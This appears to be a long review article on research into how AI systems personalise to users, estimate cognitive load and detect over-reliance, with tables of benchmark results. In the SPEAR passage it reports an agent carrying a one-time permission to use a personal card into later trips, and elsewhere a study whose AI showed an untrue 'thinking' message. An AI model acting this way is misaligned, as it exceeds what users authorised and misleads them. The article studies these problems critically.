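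Zhao and colleagues applied RLPA to Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model, and tested it on ALOE, a benchmark of conversations with known user profiles. The scores below are averages of how well the replies suited the user.

| Method | Profiles in the training format | Profiles with new kinds of attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no personalisation | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen with retrieval | 28.7 | 11.6 |
| Qwen trained to imitate good replies | 44.3 | 24.4 |
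| Qwen trained on pairs of replies | 45.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen with RLPA | 73.4 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to criticise its own replies | 74.6 | 54.7 |

GPT-4o scored slightly higher in both settings, although the researchers claim in their abstract to surpass it. Nearly matching a much larger model is still a substantial result. Most of the performance came from the response reward, which gave 66.2 when used alone, compared with 45.5 for the profile reward alone.

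The researchers also changed the simulated user's preferences at the sixth turn. RLPA's score dipped to 70.3 but rose to 82.4 by the ninth turn, while the model trained on pairs of replies fell from 71.6 to 25.7 and barely recovered. When the profile stayed fixed over a 70-turn conversation, the accuracy of RLPA's estimate of it rose from 9 to about 53 by turn 50 and then levelled off, close to the share of the profile that the user had revealed. Neither test included a break of several weeks, during which a real user might change without saying anything to the assistant.

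### A slow vector and a fast one

Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, address the difference between lasting preferences and those of one session. Their system, VARS, first turns remarks into cards that pair a condition with an action, such as "solving algebra: show each step". A few cards that seem to apply everywhere go straight into the prompt. For the rest, the system keeps a long-term vector and a session vector for each user, and scores each card as follows:

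card's score = relevance to the request + (β_L × long-term vector + β_S × session vector) · card's vector

The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the results, so a card scores higher if its vector points the same way as the user's. β_L and β_S set the weight of each user vector. The cards with the highest scores enter the prompt, and the user's next message shows how well that worked. Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" count as −1, and words such as "thanks" count for up to +1. The system then updates both vectors:

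push = g × (r − b) × (average of the chosen cards − average the system expected) / τ

long-term vector ← long-term vector + η_L × push

session vector ← (1 − λ) × session vector + η_S × push

Here r is the reward from the user's message and b is the running average of that user's rewards, so only an unusually good or bad reaction has much effect. The learning rates are η_L and η_S, and τ controls how strongly the system favours its top cards. The factor g estimates how much the choice of cards contributed to the reaction. After a strongly negative reaction, g is 0.9 if the system had found no card related to the request and 0.2 if it had found a closely related one, since in that case the model may have answered badly despite having the right notes.

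If the accountant says "thanks" after a step-by-step answer, both vectors move towards the card that asked for steps. If she says "redo", they move away from it. The session vector starts each session at zero and fades by a fraction λ at every turn. If λ is 0.1, an update keeps about 35% of its strength after ten turns. The long-term vector never fades or resets. A session vector could therefore favour brief answers on an evening when she is tired without changing what the system does on Saturday, but only if a card asking for brevity already exists.

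Hao and colleagues tested VARS on *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), a benchmark in which a language model simulates users with fixed preferences about how an assistant should help with mathematics and programming. The test included 60 users, who had an average of 43 preferences each. Each user had 60 sessions of up to ten turns, and a session timed out if it reached ten turns without a solution.

| Method | Tasks solved | Sessions timed out | Words typed by the user (in tokens) |
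|---|---|---|---|
| VARS | 55.2% | 26.4% | 193.6 |
| Written reflections after each session | 54.4% | 28.8% | 207.5 |
| No memory | 54.3% | 29.2% | 232.9 |
| Full history in the prompt | 52.4% | 31.4% | 213.7 |
| Retrieval without user vectors | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188.4 |
| All cards in the prompt | 50.9% | 33.4% | 226.8 |

VARS reduced timeouts and typing compared with written reflections, but the difference in tasks solved could easily be due to chance. An assistant with no memory solved almost as many tasks, and three of the memory methods did worse than no memory.

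It is less clear that each vector has its intended effect. In a smaller test of 150 sessions per version, the full system timed out in 16 sessions, compared with 19 without the long-term vector and 22 without the session vector. Differences this small are weak evidence. After 60 sessions, the average long-term vector had a length of only 0.0033. Unless other settings magnify it, a vector that short can reorder only cards with nearly equal scores.

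### New users and stale profiles

With a new user, a system has no history to learn from, a problem called cold start. *PRISM-X* trained partly with each person's own vector and partly with a generic vector shared by everyone, which the system could then give to newcomers. VARS starts both of its vectors at zero and relies on ordinary retrieval until the user reacts. RLPA tries to learn quickly within the first conversation.

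Demographic guesses are a poor substitute for knowing a user's preferences. In *PRISM-X*, prompts containing facts such as age, gender and employment received an average rating of 52, compared with 59 for prompts that also summarised the person's preferences. Because the personal vectors added little to pooled training, a new user probably loses little on average by starting with a good general policy, at least in short conversations.

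An established user presents the opposite problem, because much of the system's information about them may be out of date. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape et al., 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks to see how often preferences change. Participants named an experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may be ordinary inconsistency in how people rate. Broad wishes about AI seem steadier. In *PRISM-X*, 92% of participants agreed that the description of good AI behaviour they had written two years earlier still held.

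Li and colleagues then built a benchmark of simulated six-month histories in which an event changes a user's preference but the user doesn't say so. In one example, a user who enjoyed Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct answers. All 25 models tested chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong answers, and the best model answered 52.8% of questions correctly. The researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history, which partly explains the low scores. Two of the newest models had trouble inferring the new preference but could use it when told. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points.

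After an event such as a promotion, an assistant would probably do better to ask whether the user's preferences have changed than to infer that they have. By the study's own measure, more than four in five events did not change people's preferences, so an assistant that revised its profile after every promotion would usually be wrong. A new chief executive, for example, may still enjoy Socratic discussion.

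When a user does state a change in preference, whether the system stops using the old one can depend on how it stores memories. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) follows a test user who gives up spicy food and pork. A system that repeatedly rewrote a single summary crossed out the old tastes, while one that retrieved similar passages kept returning them. The long-term vector in VARS has a related weakness: an old preference stays in it until enough bad reactions remove it.

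### When "this time" becomes every time

Some permissions should never enter the profile. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026), a position paper on AI agents that act for their users, gives an invented example about business travel. The company's payment account is unavailable, so the user tells the agent, "Use my personal card this time; I will request reimbursement." On the next trip the agent proposes the personal card again, and the user accepts because it is convenient. Each acceptance makes the next one more likely, and after a few repetitions the user is routinely lending money to their employer without anyone having chosen that arrangement.

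The methods above could easily produce this result. VARS treats a user's "thanks" as evidence in favour of the cards it used, whether the user likes the arrangement or is merely in a hurry. It also treats some preferences as universal because their conditions are described very briefly, so a card that omits "only while the company account is down" could apply everywhere. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that memory systems often store a preference as a general instruction, without its context.

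A memory system could store an expiry condition with each permission. In *CAPTURE* (2026), participants judged whether each preference a system had extracted was genuine, temporary, context-specific or incorrect. A memory system would need to make the same distinctions. Long and Chilton suggest that when circumstances change, the system ask, "The company account is available again. Switch back?" This lets the user decide when the choice matters, but they have to answer an extra question.

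### How much of the evidence comes from real people?

RLPA and VARS were both tested entirely on simulated users. *COPE* (2026), which updates user vectors over 51 interactions, explains that researchers do this because recruiting many people for such a long process is expensive and requires careful privacy protection. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 benchmarks of memory and personalisation, including its own. Nine consist of generated conversations, and only four use real conversations between people and AI systems.

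Simulated users can help show which method works better on average, but they are poor evidence that a method suits a particular person. *PRISM-X* had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile. On average, the simulated users ranked the four versions of the model almost exactly as people did. But after reading a participant's own conversations, the simulated user picked that person's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

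*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026), the best long trial with real people, found little evidence that more memory makes users happier. Forty people talked to an AI diary companion for four months, with each of 1,872 sessions randomly assigned to one of seven memory set-ups, from a summary of earlier conversations to the full history. Accuracy on standard memory questions rose from 19.7% to 70.1% with more memory, but satisfaction stayed flat. Every set-up included the summary, so the trial doesn't show that memory as a whole is useless.

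Part of the explanation may be that users rarely need the companion to remember earlier conversations. Participants explicitly referred to an earlier conversation, or reacted to the companion's memory of one, in too few sessions to affect the average much. When they did refer back, the companion with the full history could answer 78.8% of direct questions about the subject, but only 22% of its natural replies showed that it remembered. Participants gave higher ratings to sessions in which it did show this, but that comparison rests on 48 sessions, and the difference could have other causes.

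*RealCompanion* contains 27,218 messages from ten relationships between a person and an AI companion, lasting up to 120 days. Only 3.4% of sampled messages depended on anything outside the current thread, and the systems tested were barely better than chance at detecting them. The systems could reconstruct much of a person's character, but they also added traits the person had never revealed. RLPA's profile reward can encourage this kind of error.

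In a small trial for MultiSessionCollab, 19 people each completed three sessions. An assistant with memory needed fewer turns and left them more satisfied than one without. Its learned preferences still worked less well than preferences that participants restated during the session.

### A preference is not a skill

Even if these methods worked perfectly, the accountant's profile in week 30 would record that she likes being given finished loan schedules but not whether she could still build one herself, and neither RLPA nor VARS rewards the assistant for finding that out.

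The usual signs of success would also be misleading. Hao and colleagues count it as an improvement when users type less. In a 14-day trial of an emotional-support companion, *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) found that participants' opening messages became about 3% shorter each day while their ratings of its helpfulness rose. Participants may have learned what the companion needed to know. But an accountant who only forwards finished work also types little, and her sessions would rank among the system's best if judged by her effort and satisfaction.

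## Can a system tell when a user is overloaded, and does responding help?

A short message from the accountant can mean that everything is clear, or that she is too tired to explain what isn't. To tell the difference, an assistant needs to estimate her cognitive load. A theory from education researchers about where this load comes from suggests that an assistant should remove only some of it.

### Load from the task and load from the presentation

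Cognitive load theory starts from the limits of working memory, which can process only a few new items at once. Long-term memory holds far more, organised into units of knowledge called schemas. Someone who has a schema for a subject can treat many related items as one, which leaves room for others. When a task demands more than working memory can handle, both learning and performance suffer.

Intrinsic load comes from the task itself and depends on how many interacting elements a person has to keep in mind at once. *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* gives bold and italic text in Excel as an easy case, since a user can learn each feature separately. The accountant's question about loan interest is harder. Interest lowers profit and cash, cash limits how much of the loan the company can repay, and the remaining loan determines the next interest payment. She has to grasp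 the whole loop to understand any part of it. An experienced modeller knows the loop as a single schema, so the same question puts much less load on them.

Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented. If a reply uses two names for the same spreadsheet line, or digresses into tax law, the accountant has to do extra work that teaches her nothing about the loan. Older versions of the theory add a third kind, germane load, for the effort of building schemas. *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* quotes a researcher who considers the third kind redundant, unless it means the working memory a person devotes to the intrinsic load. An assistant can reduce extraneous load by writing better replies. It can spread intrinsic load over several steps, but it can remove it only by doing part of the task for the user.

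### Four ways to measure load

| Measure | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Asks the person directly | Interrupts the work or comes after it |
| Body signals | Continuous, with no questions to answer | Needs sensors, and other causes can produce the same signal |
| Behaviour, such as pauses and mouse movements | Cheap to collect | A pause can mean confusion or careful thought |
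| Transcript | Already available to the assistant | Shows what people wrote, which may not reflect how hard they found it |

The standard workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), people rated mental demand and effort higher after a complex chatbot dialogue than after a simple one, and also took longer to respond. But a single rating at the end cannot show which reply raised the load. NASA-TLX also doesn't separate intrinsic from extraneous load, although education researchers have built questionnaires that try to, such as those in *Development and Validation of Two Instruments*.

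Speech could provide a continuous estimate of a user's load. In *Predicting Cognitive Load from Speech and Interaction Dynamics in Dyadic Conversations*, Chowdhury (2026) used recordings of 53 pairs of people working together on up to nine tasks over video. Chowdhury trained a model to predict the participants' NASA-TLX workload ratings and tested it on pairs left out of training. Using only the timing of speech and the switches between speakers, the model scored 0.51 for time pressure on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. The best result for mental demand was 0.32, and the model was close to useless for frustration. Chowdhury warns that the timing may partly reveal which task the pair was doing. A hurried task makes people interrupt each other, and a model can learn this pattern without detecting how loaded anyone feels.

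A system can't hear tone of voice in a text chat, but it can notice when users repeat themselves. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) analysed more than 84,000 ChatGPT and Gemini conversations about finance and health, counting how often people repeated or reworded a request or asked for clarification after an apparent misunderstanding. Longer replies were not consistently associated with more of these signs of difficulty. Among short replies, a more varied vocabulary was associated with less repeated prompting, but this association weakened as replies grew longer. An assistant that shortened its answers whenever a user seemed lost could therefore make the difficulty worse. The paper does not claim to measure load directly, and the signs it counts miss users who give up without asking again.

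### Estimating load from a transcript

In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to learn more from transcripts by mapping one task in great detail. They analysed the work of 34 finance professionals, who had up to ten hours to value a fictional tyre manufacturer with help from GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. Prompts averaged 34 words and responses 404.

The researchers broke the valuation down into subtasks, such as choosing a discount rate, and had 87 other finance professionals correct the list. They then labelled by hand which subtasks each prompt and response dealt with. They measured a subtask's intrinsic load by adding up its scores on seven features, including how open-ended it is and how much its parts depend on one another, so the total is the same whoever does the subtask.

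Their estimate of extraneous load measures how badly the assistant's responses fit what the user is working on. It uses a graph of finance concepts, in which a longer path between two concepts means a weaker connection. Suppose the user asks how to project cash flows and the response explains how to choose comparable companies. This counts as a worse match on the graph because the two subjects belong to different phases of the work, whereas a general measure of similarity might rate it as a good match because both belong to valuation. The calculation also includes what both sides said earlier about the same subtask. It checks whether the response covers what the user raised and whether anything new in it connects back to the user's request.

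Finally, valuation experts graded each subtask in the finished reports from 0 to 5. Combining the grades with the load estimates gave 1,178 observations, each covering one person's work on one subtask. One of the main models was:

quality = 2.81 + 0.35 × AI content used − 0.15 × intrinsic load − 0.47 × extraneous load

The three quantities on the right are measured in standard deviations from their averages, and the model also adjusts for each person. So when a subtask's extraneous load was one standard deviation above average, the work scored about half a point lower, roughly three times the difference for intrinsic load.

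One explanation, from cognitive load theory, is that effort spent on intrinsic load at least advances the valuation, while effort spent reconciling a confusing reply doesn't. The ratio could also reflect how the researchers measured the two loads, since a standard deviation of one is not necessarily the same amount of mental effort as a standard deviation of the other. The intrinsic score also doesn't account for who is doing the subtask, so it captures a person's actual difficulty only roughly, which tends to make the effect of intrinsic load look smaller.

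Causation could also run the other way. A participant who didn't understand discount rates might have written muddled prompts, received muddled responses and produced a poor valuation, even if the responses did no harm. Lepine and colleagues did not assign participants to a high-load or low-load assistant, and they present their results as associations and their estimates as proxies. The pattern held across 86 versions of the calculation, and the extraneous score correlated moderately with standard readability formulas. But they did not compare the score with NASA-TLX ratings or body signals from the same people.

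The association was stronger for less experienced participants (−0.61) than for more experienced ones (−0.22), and the weaker result could have been due to chance. This fits the theory, since experts' schemas leave them more capacity to deal with a confusing reply. However, participants with more years of experience also tended to have lower grades overall, which is odd and a reason to be cautious about comparing people in such a small sample.

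### Changes of subject, and how long they matter

Lepine and colleagues also looked for specific behaviour behind the extraneous load. The clearest predictor of poor work was task switching, in which the assistant introduces a subtask the user didn't ask for or the conversation jumps between subtasks. An increase of one standard deviation in task switching was associated with a grade 0.27 points lower. After accounting for task switching, extra concepts and omitted parts of a request had no clear association with grades. The accountant might therefore cope with a long answer about loan interest but lose her place when the assistant adds an unrequested section on valuing the whole company.

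This habit may come from training. Raters who compare single answers could easily prefer the one that covers more ground, because they don't have to fit it into hours of work. Lepine and colleagues similarly suggest that training rewards a model for elaborating on whatever structure the prompt has, even when the user would benefit from a simpler one.

The paper describes high load as persistent, measured separately for prompts and responses. In a prompt, "load" means how scattered the user's message is. If a prompt was one standard deviation more scattered than usual, the user's next prompt was still 0.27 above their usual level. The corresponding figure for consecutive responses was 0.17. A scattered prompt also made the response to it slightly more scattered, by 0.09, but a scattered response had no reliable effect on the user's next prompt.

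The researchers call these patterns self-sustaining, which seems too strong. If 27% of a disturbance remains in the next prompt, only about 7% remains in the one after that. The effect of a single muddled message mostly fades, so an assistant would do better to adapt after several in a row than after one. The results do suggest that it can't rely on the user or its own default behaviour to make the exchange simpler, since neither side reliably simplified what the other had written.

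### An experiment on the timing of help

To find out whether responding to overload helps, researchers have to vary the response. Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, with 32 people answering general-knowledge questions on a computer. Electrodes on two fingers measured skin conductance, which changes with arousal, and the browser recorded how often the mouse hovered or changed vertical direction. The system used two formulas to estimate overload from these signals and took the higher estimate. When that estimate passed a threshold, a pop-up offered help. Participants who accepted could select any part of the question for a small language model to explain.

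Everyone began with a block of 20 questions in which they rated their own load, and the system used these ratings to calibrate the formulas to each person. Three more blocks of 20 followed in random order. In the well-timed condition, the threshold changed after every question according to these rules:

| What happened | Change in threshold |
|---|---|
| No help offered, right answer | +1 |
| No help offered, wrong answer | −4 |
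| Help accepted, right answer | −1 |
| Help accepted, wrong answer | −2 |
| Help declined, right answer | +4 |
| Help declined, wrong answer | +2 |

A lower threshold means more frequent offers. The mistimed condition reversed the sign of every threshold change, and the random condition changed the threshold by arbitrary amounts within the same range.

Participants answered 41% of questions correctly in the calibration block, 62% with well-timed help, 51% with mistimed help and 55% with random help. The rise from 41% to 62% overstates the benefit of timing because the calibration block always came first, so practice and the help itself could account for some of the gain. Mistimed and random help are fairer comparisons because their order varied. In a mixed-effects model, which allows for differences between participants, accuracy with well-timed help was an estimated 10 points higher than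 with mistimed help (p < 0.001) and 7 points higher than with random help (p = 0.008). Participants also reported less effort with well-timed help.

Even these differences may not be due to timing alone, because participants also received more explanations in the well-timed block. They accepted help on an average of 9.8 questions in that block, compared with 6.0 and 6.8 in the others. They may have accepted more because the offers came at better moments, as Liu and colleagues believe.

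The experiment also provides little evidence about the value of the sensors, because all three conditions used them and differed only in how the threshold moved. The formulas included each question's known difficulty, and the rules depended on whether the answer was right. An assistant helping with a financial model has neither. A version that used difficulty and past answers without electrodes might have done as well, but the researchers did not test one. For 61% of questions, the well-timed system, using all these inputs, agreed with participants' own reports of whether they needed help.

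### From laboratory brain signals to conversation

Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, is a more direct way to detect mental effort. In laboratory tasks, higher workload usually goes with stronger slow (theta) waves at the front of the head and weaker alpha waves further back. It is less certain whether a classifier trained on such tasks works in a conversation.

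*Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot with four people, two of whom were tested for workload. Each of these two alternated between subtracting numbers and relaxing while 64 electrodes recorded their brain activity. Classifiers trained on the recordings distinguished the two activities 67.8% of the time for one person and 81.0% for the other, compared with about 50% for guessing. The participants then took part in a spelling contest with a voice assistant, with words ranging from "book" to "antidisestablishmentarianism".

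The first participant's estimated workload rose steadily over the ten rounds. The second participant's peaked around round seven and then fell, with no statistically significant overall trend. The researchers suggest that this person may have given up on the hardest words. If so, a low reading can come from someone who has stopped trying. Because the words got harder as the session went on, the first participant's rise could partly reflect fatigue or longer stretches of speech. Nobody asked the participants how heavy the workload felt.

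A second classifier, meant to detect whether a person agrees with what the system just did, transferred less well to conversation. The researchers trained it on reactions to a cursor that jumped towards or away from a target. During conversation, its output fluctuated constantly and did not clearly respond to the words that should have surprised the listener. A cursor jump happens at a known instant, but disagreement with a sentence can build up over several words.

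EEG can also mislead when researchers use it to compare assistants. In *Prism*, Liao, Liao and Zhao (2026) built an assistant that asks its clarifying questions in a logical order, such as a traveller's destination before their activities. Twenty people used it and three other systems. Prism cut the time per task by 34.8% compared with one of the others, received the highest ratings and produced the lowest overall EEG power, which the researchers interpreted as the lowest load. But participants apparently used the four systems in a fixed order, with Prism first, and EEG power rose from each system to the next, which tiredness or drying electrodes could also explain. Total power is also a doubtful measure of load because theta and alpha waves normally move in opposite directions as load changes.

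### What the accountant's assistant could do

Suppose the accountant has asked about loan interest in three different ways in ten minutes. Her assistant can't tell whether she is tired, missing some background or struggling with a bad explanation. It could still stop introducing new subjects, answer only the part she is working on and list related topics by name for her to open later. Lepine and colleagues propose a design like this, in which the system lists the subtasks from the user's last few messages and holds back anything outside that list. If the assistant has misjudged her load, she loses little, because she can open anything it held back with one click.

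*Towards Attention-Aware Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a more intrusive response, in which an assistant connected to an EEG headset and an eye tracker suggests a break or a summary of key points. Its user study was still being planned. The accountant is unlikely to wear an EEG headset at work, and an employer who asked her to might face legal limits on emotion recognition. The single-session sensor studies above also don't show whether a calibration made on Monday would still work on Thursday.

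Much of the benefit may not require estimating the user's state. Prism puts its questions in order for everyone, and a developer could train an assistant not to change the subject unprompted with any user. Information about the individual user is more useful for choices that help some people and hinder others. For example, breaking an explanation into small steps helps beginners but can slow experts down.

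### When the effort is the point

To learn how to build a loan schedule, the accountant has to work out for herself how interest, cash and the loan balance are related, which takes effort. A clearer layout leaves her more capacity for this, but a finished schedule removes the need to do it.

*Disrupting Cognitive Passivity* (Ahn, Kim and Bach, 2026) describes two mistakes an assistant can make. Giving a ready-made answer to someone who needs to reason causes passivity, and questioning an expert who only wants confirmation causes friction. Friction is easy to notice because the expert gets annoyed, but a passive novice feels helped and may not realise that anything is missing. The paper cites a study by Bastani and others in which students with GPT-4 did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it.

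The overload experiment could not have detected such a loss, because it scored answers that people gave while help was available. The system also lowers its threshold for offering help whenever a participant accepts an offer, whether or not the answer is right, so someone who always accepts will get offers more and more easily. Some participants began to wait for the pop-up and became frustrated when it didn't appear. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a hint and giving a worked example only if the person keeps struggling. They also suggest that moderate rises in skin conductance may indicate productive effort, while sharp or prolonged rises may indicate distress, but they have not tested this.

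Training an assistant to minimise signs of load could make the problem worse. Wang and colleagues found that people prompted repeatedly and asked for clarification more often when they were trying to learn something than when they were looking up a fact. The easiest way to remove those signs would therefore be to give the accountant answers instead of teaching the material.

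## Can a system tell when a user trusts it, or themselves, too much?

An accountant who gets answers instead of lessons has to judge each answer, often without the knowledge to check it. She can accept a bad answer or reject a good one. To help her avoid both mistakes, an assistant would need to determine how much she trusts it and herself, and whether her trust in each is justified.

### Confidence, trust and reliance

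Trust is a person's belief that the system will help them reach their goals. Self-confidence concerns the person's own answers, and reliance is behaviour. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people rely on a system for reasons other than trust, such as saving time. With a report due in an hour, the accountant may paste in the assistant's formula even though she doubts it. She may also trust the assistant completely but write the formula herself on a quiet day, for practice.

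Reliance is the easiest of the three to measure. In a typical experiment, a person answers a question, sees the AI's answer and then makes a final choice. Many researchers count only the cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, because someone who agreed from the start may not have relied on it.

| | User switches to the AI's answer | User rejects the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
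| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| AI is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

Suppose the accountant and her assistant disagree about 20 formulas. The assistant is right about 12, and she rejects its advice on 3 of those, so her under-reliance is 3/12, or 25%. It is wrong about the other 8, and she switches to its answer on 4 of them, so her over-reliance is 4/8, or 50%. A warning that made her doubt all the assistant's advice would lower her over-reliance but probably raise her under-reliance, so a study has to report both. Some researchers divide by all tasks instead, which gives much lower rates for the same behaviour.

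This method suits chatbots poorly because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, a conversation has no single moment when the user accepts advice, and a user may adopt a reply's argument while rejecting its recommendation. An alternative is to plant errors in the replies and see which survive in the finished work. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, did this with 77 people who solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. Those who let few errors through tended to read the task carefully first and to edit what they pasted. The others showed the signs of over-reliance already described, such as copy-pasting. An assistant could watch for such habits during a conversation, but unlike the researchers, it wouldn't know which of its claims were false.

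### Changing the explanation when trust is high or low

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested whether an assistant should explain itself differently as a user's trust changes. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence figure, and then answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version that overstated its confidence.

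When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. These figures pool all the participants, so they partly reflect differences between trusting and sceptical doctors, and they don't show how much one doctor's behaviour changes from problem to problem.

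In the adaptive version, the assistant added a few sentences supporting its answer when a participant's trust was below 5. When trust was above 8, it gave one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. The supporting explanations cut under-reliance at low trust by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and the AI, and the counter-explanations cut over-reliance at high trust by 10% to 23%. Neither reduction was offset by an equal increase in the opposite error, and final decisions became more accurate.

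Timing mattered, because the same explanations worked less well when everyone saw them all the time. Constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. With the overconfident AI, constant counter-explanations left highly trusting users worse off than no explanation. Making people pause for ten seconds when their trust was high also reduced over-reliance, although it gave them no new information. When their trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help, and it was untrue because the simulated AI did no extra reasoning.

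Srinivasan and Thomason then replaced the simulation with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, and tested it on the science questions with 30 people in each group.

| | Ordinary advice | Advice adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final decisions at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

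The model answered each question ten times. The system gave the majority answer as its advice and drew its counter-explanations from the minority answers. If a stronger model made the same mistake all ten times, the system would have no counter-explanation, so the method could fail where over-reliance is hardest to notice.

### Estimating trust without asking

These systems relied on users to report their trust after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate trust from the interaction alone, using measures such as the AI's accuracy on the last five problems, a running score of its successes and failures, and a regression model trained on other users. The best estimate had a correlation of about 0.51 with reported trust.

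No method scored above 0.5 on F1 at picking out moments of high or low trust. F1 is high only if a method catches most such moments and raises few false alarms. At 0.5, a method that caught half of the high-trust moments would also be wrong in half of its alarms. Counter-explanations lost much of their benefit when given constantly, so frequent false alarms could undo the gain from adapting. The estimates also depended on knowing whether the AI had been right, which an assistant helping with a valuation usually doesn't learn.

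An assistant can detect excessive trust only by comparing the user's trust with its own accuracy on the kind of question at hand. A trust rating of 9 out of 10 may be reasonable for questions about spreadsheet syntax, which the assistant nearly always gets right, but too high for its growth forecasts. The adaptive system compared trust with fixed thresholds and did not account for the AI's reliability, a limitation that Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge.

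### A learned policy for choosing the form of help

The researchers chose those thresholds by hand. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead had a system learn which form of help suits which person and moment. Participants chose the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person, such as a cook who wants to become more flexible. For each question, the system could do one of four things:

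- give no help
- give an explanation without a recommendation
- give a recommendation with an explanation
- offer a button that revealed both.

The system based its choice on a state with five parts: the concept that the question tested (such as safety or exercise intensity), whether the AI's recommendation was right, what the person knew at the start, how well they had done on this concept so far, and their need for cognition. Need for cognition is a stable trait, a person's inclination to do demanding thinking that nobody requires of them. The researchers measured it with four questionnaire items and split people into high and low groups. This gave 64 possible states.

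The reward combined two objectives:

r = (1 − λ) × p + λ × d

Here p is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly, and d is 1 if they later answer a test question on the same concept correctly without help. Setting λ to 0 rewards only immediate accuracy, and setting it to 1 rewards only learning.

The method was offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data instead of experimenting on users as it goes. The researchers first gave 142 people varied, largely random help on 24 questions each. The system then estimated Q(s, a), the long-run value of giving help a in state s, by going through the records repeatedly and applying this update:

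Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (best Q in the next state) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets the size of each correction, and γ is the weight on later rewards, as in RLPA. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0, a correct answer raises an estimate of 0.60 to 0.64. For the accuracy policy, both λ and γ were 0, so the system in effect chose the help after which people in that state had most often been right. For the learning policy, λ was 1 and γ was 0.99. The data were thin for this purpose, because 3,408 recorded answers spread across 64 states and four kinds of help average about 13 per combination.

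Buçinca and colleagues tested the policies on new participants, 316 in the first experiment and 964 in the second.

| Comparison | Accuracy now | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: learned policy against a recommendation and explanation every time | Learned policy better in both groups | No significant difference |
| Experiment 1: accuracy policy against learning policy | Accuracy policy better, high need for cognition only | Learning policy better, low need for cognition only |
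| Experiment 2: learned policy against two fixed kinds of help and random help | Learned policy better in both groups | No significant difference |
| Experiment 2: accuracy policy against learning policy | Accuracy policy better in both groups | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition reached 75% accuracy with the accuracy policy, compared with 71% for the AI alone and 59% for people alone. It is unusual for people working with AI to do better than both. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

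However, the accuracy policy's state included whether the AI was right, which is information no real assistant has. The policy worked largely by withholding help when the AI was wrong, but a developer who could identify wrong answers that reliably would correct them instead. Buçinca and colleagues concede that including this information is an unrealistic simplification. A real system would have only an estimate of its own uncertainty, and the experiments don't show how much of the gain would remain.

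The learning policy varied with people's need for cognition much more clearly than the accuracy policy did. It more often gave people low in need for cognition an explanation without a recommendation, leaving them to draw their own conclusion. Offering help on request was less suited to getting them to think. They clicked to see the advice only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for people high in need for cognition.

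The second experiment also suggests that over-reliance may not always come from a lack of thinking. People low in need for cognition learned more when they always got only an explanation than when they always got a recommendation too, but they also followed the AI's errors more often. They may have thought about a misleading explanation and found it convincing, in which case an assistant that checked only for careless copying would miss their over-reliance.

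Few later systems have gone as far. Of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, only nine learned their policy for when and how to intervene, ten modelled uncertainty about the human, and eleven observed people beyond a single episode. The Llama test above used a language model, but with hand-set rules.

### How an AI's confidence affects the user's own

An assistant that tries to measure a user's confidence may also change it. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asked 270 people to use facts such as age and occupation to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 alongside an AI and 40 alone again, and stated their confidence each time. The AI was right on 80% of its questions, and its stated confidence averaged 80.4%. People working without it were right about 64% of the time.

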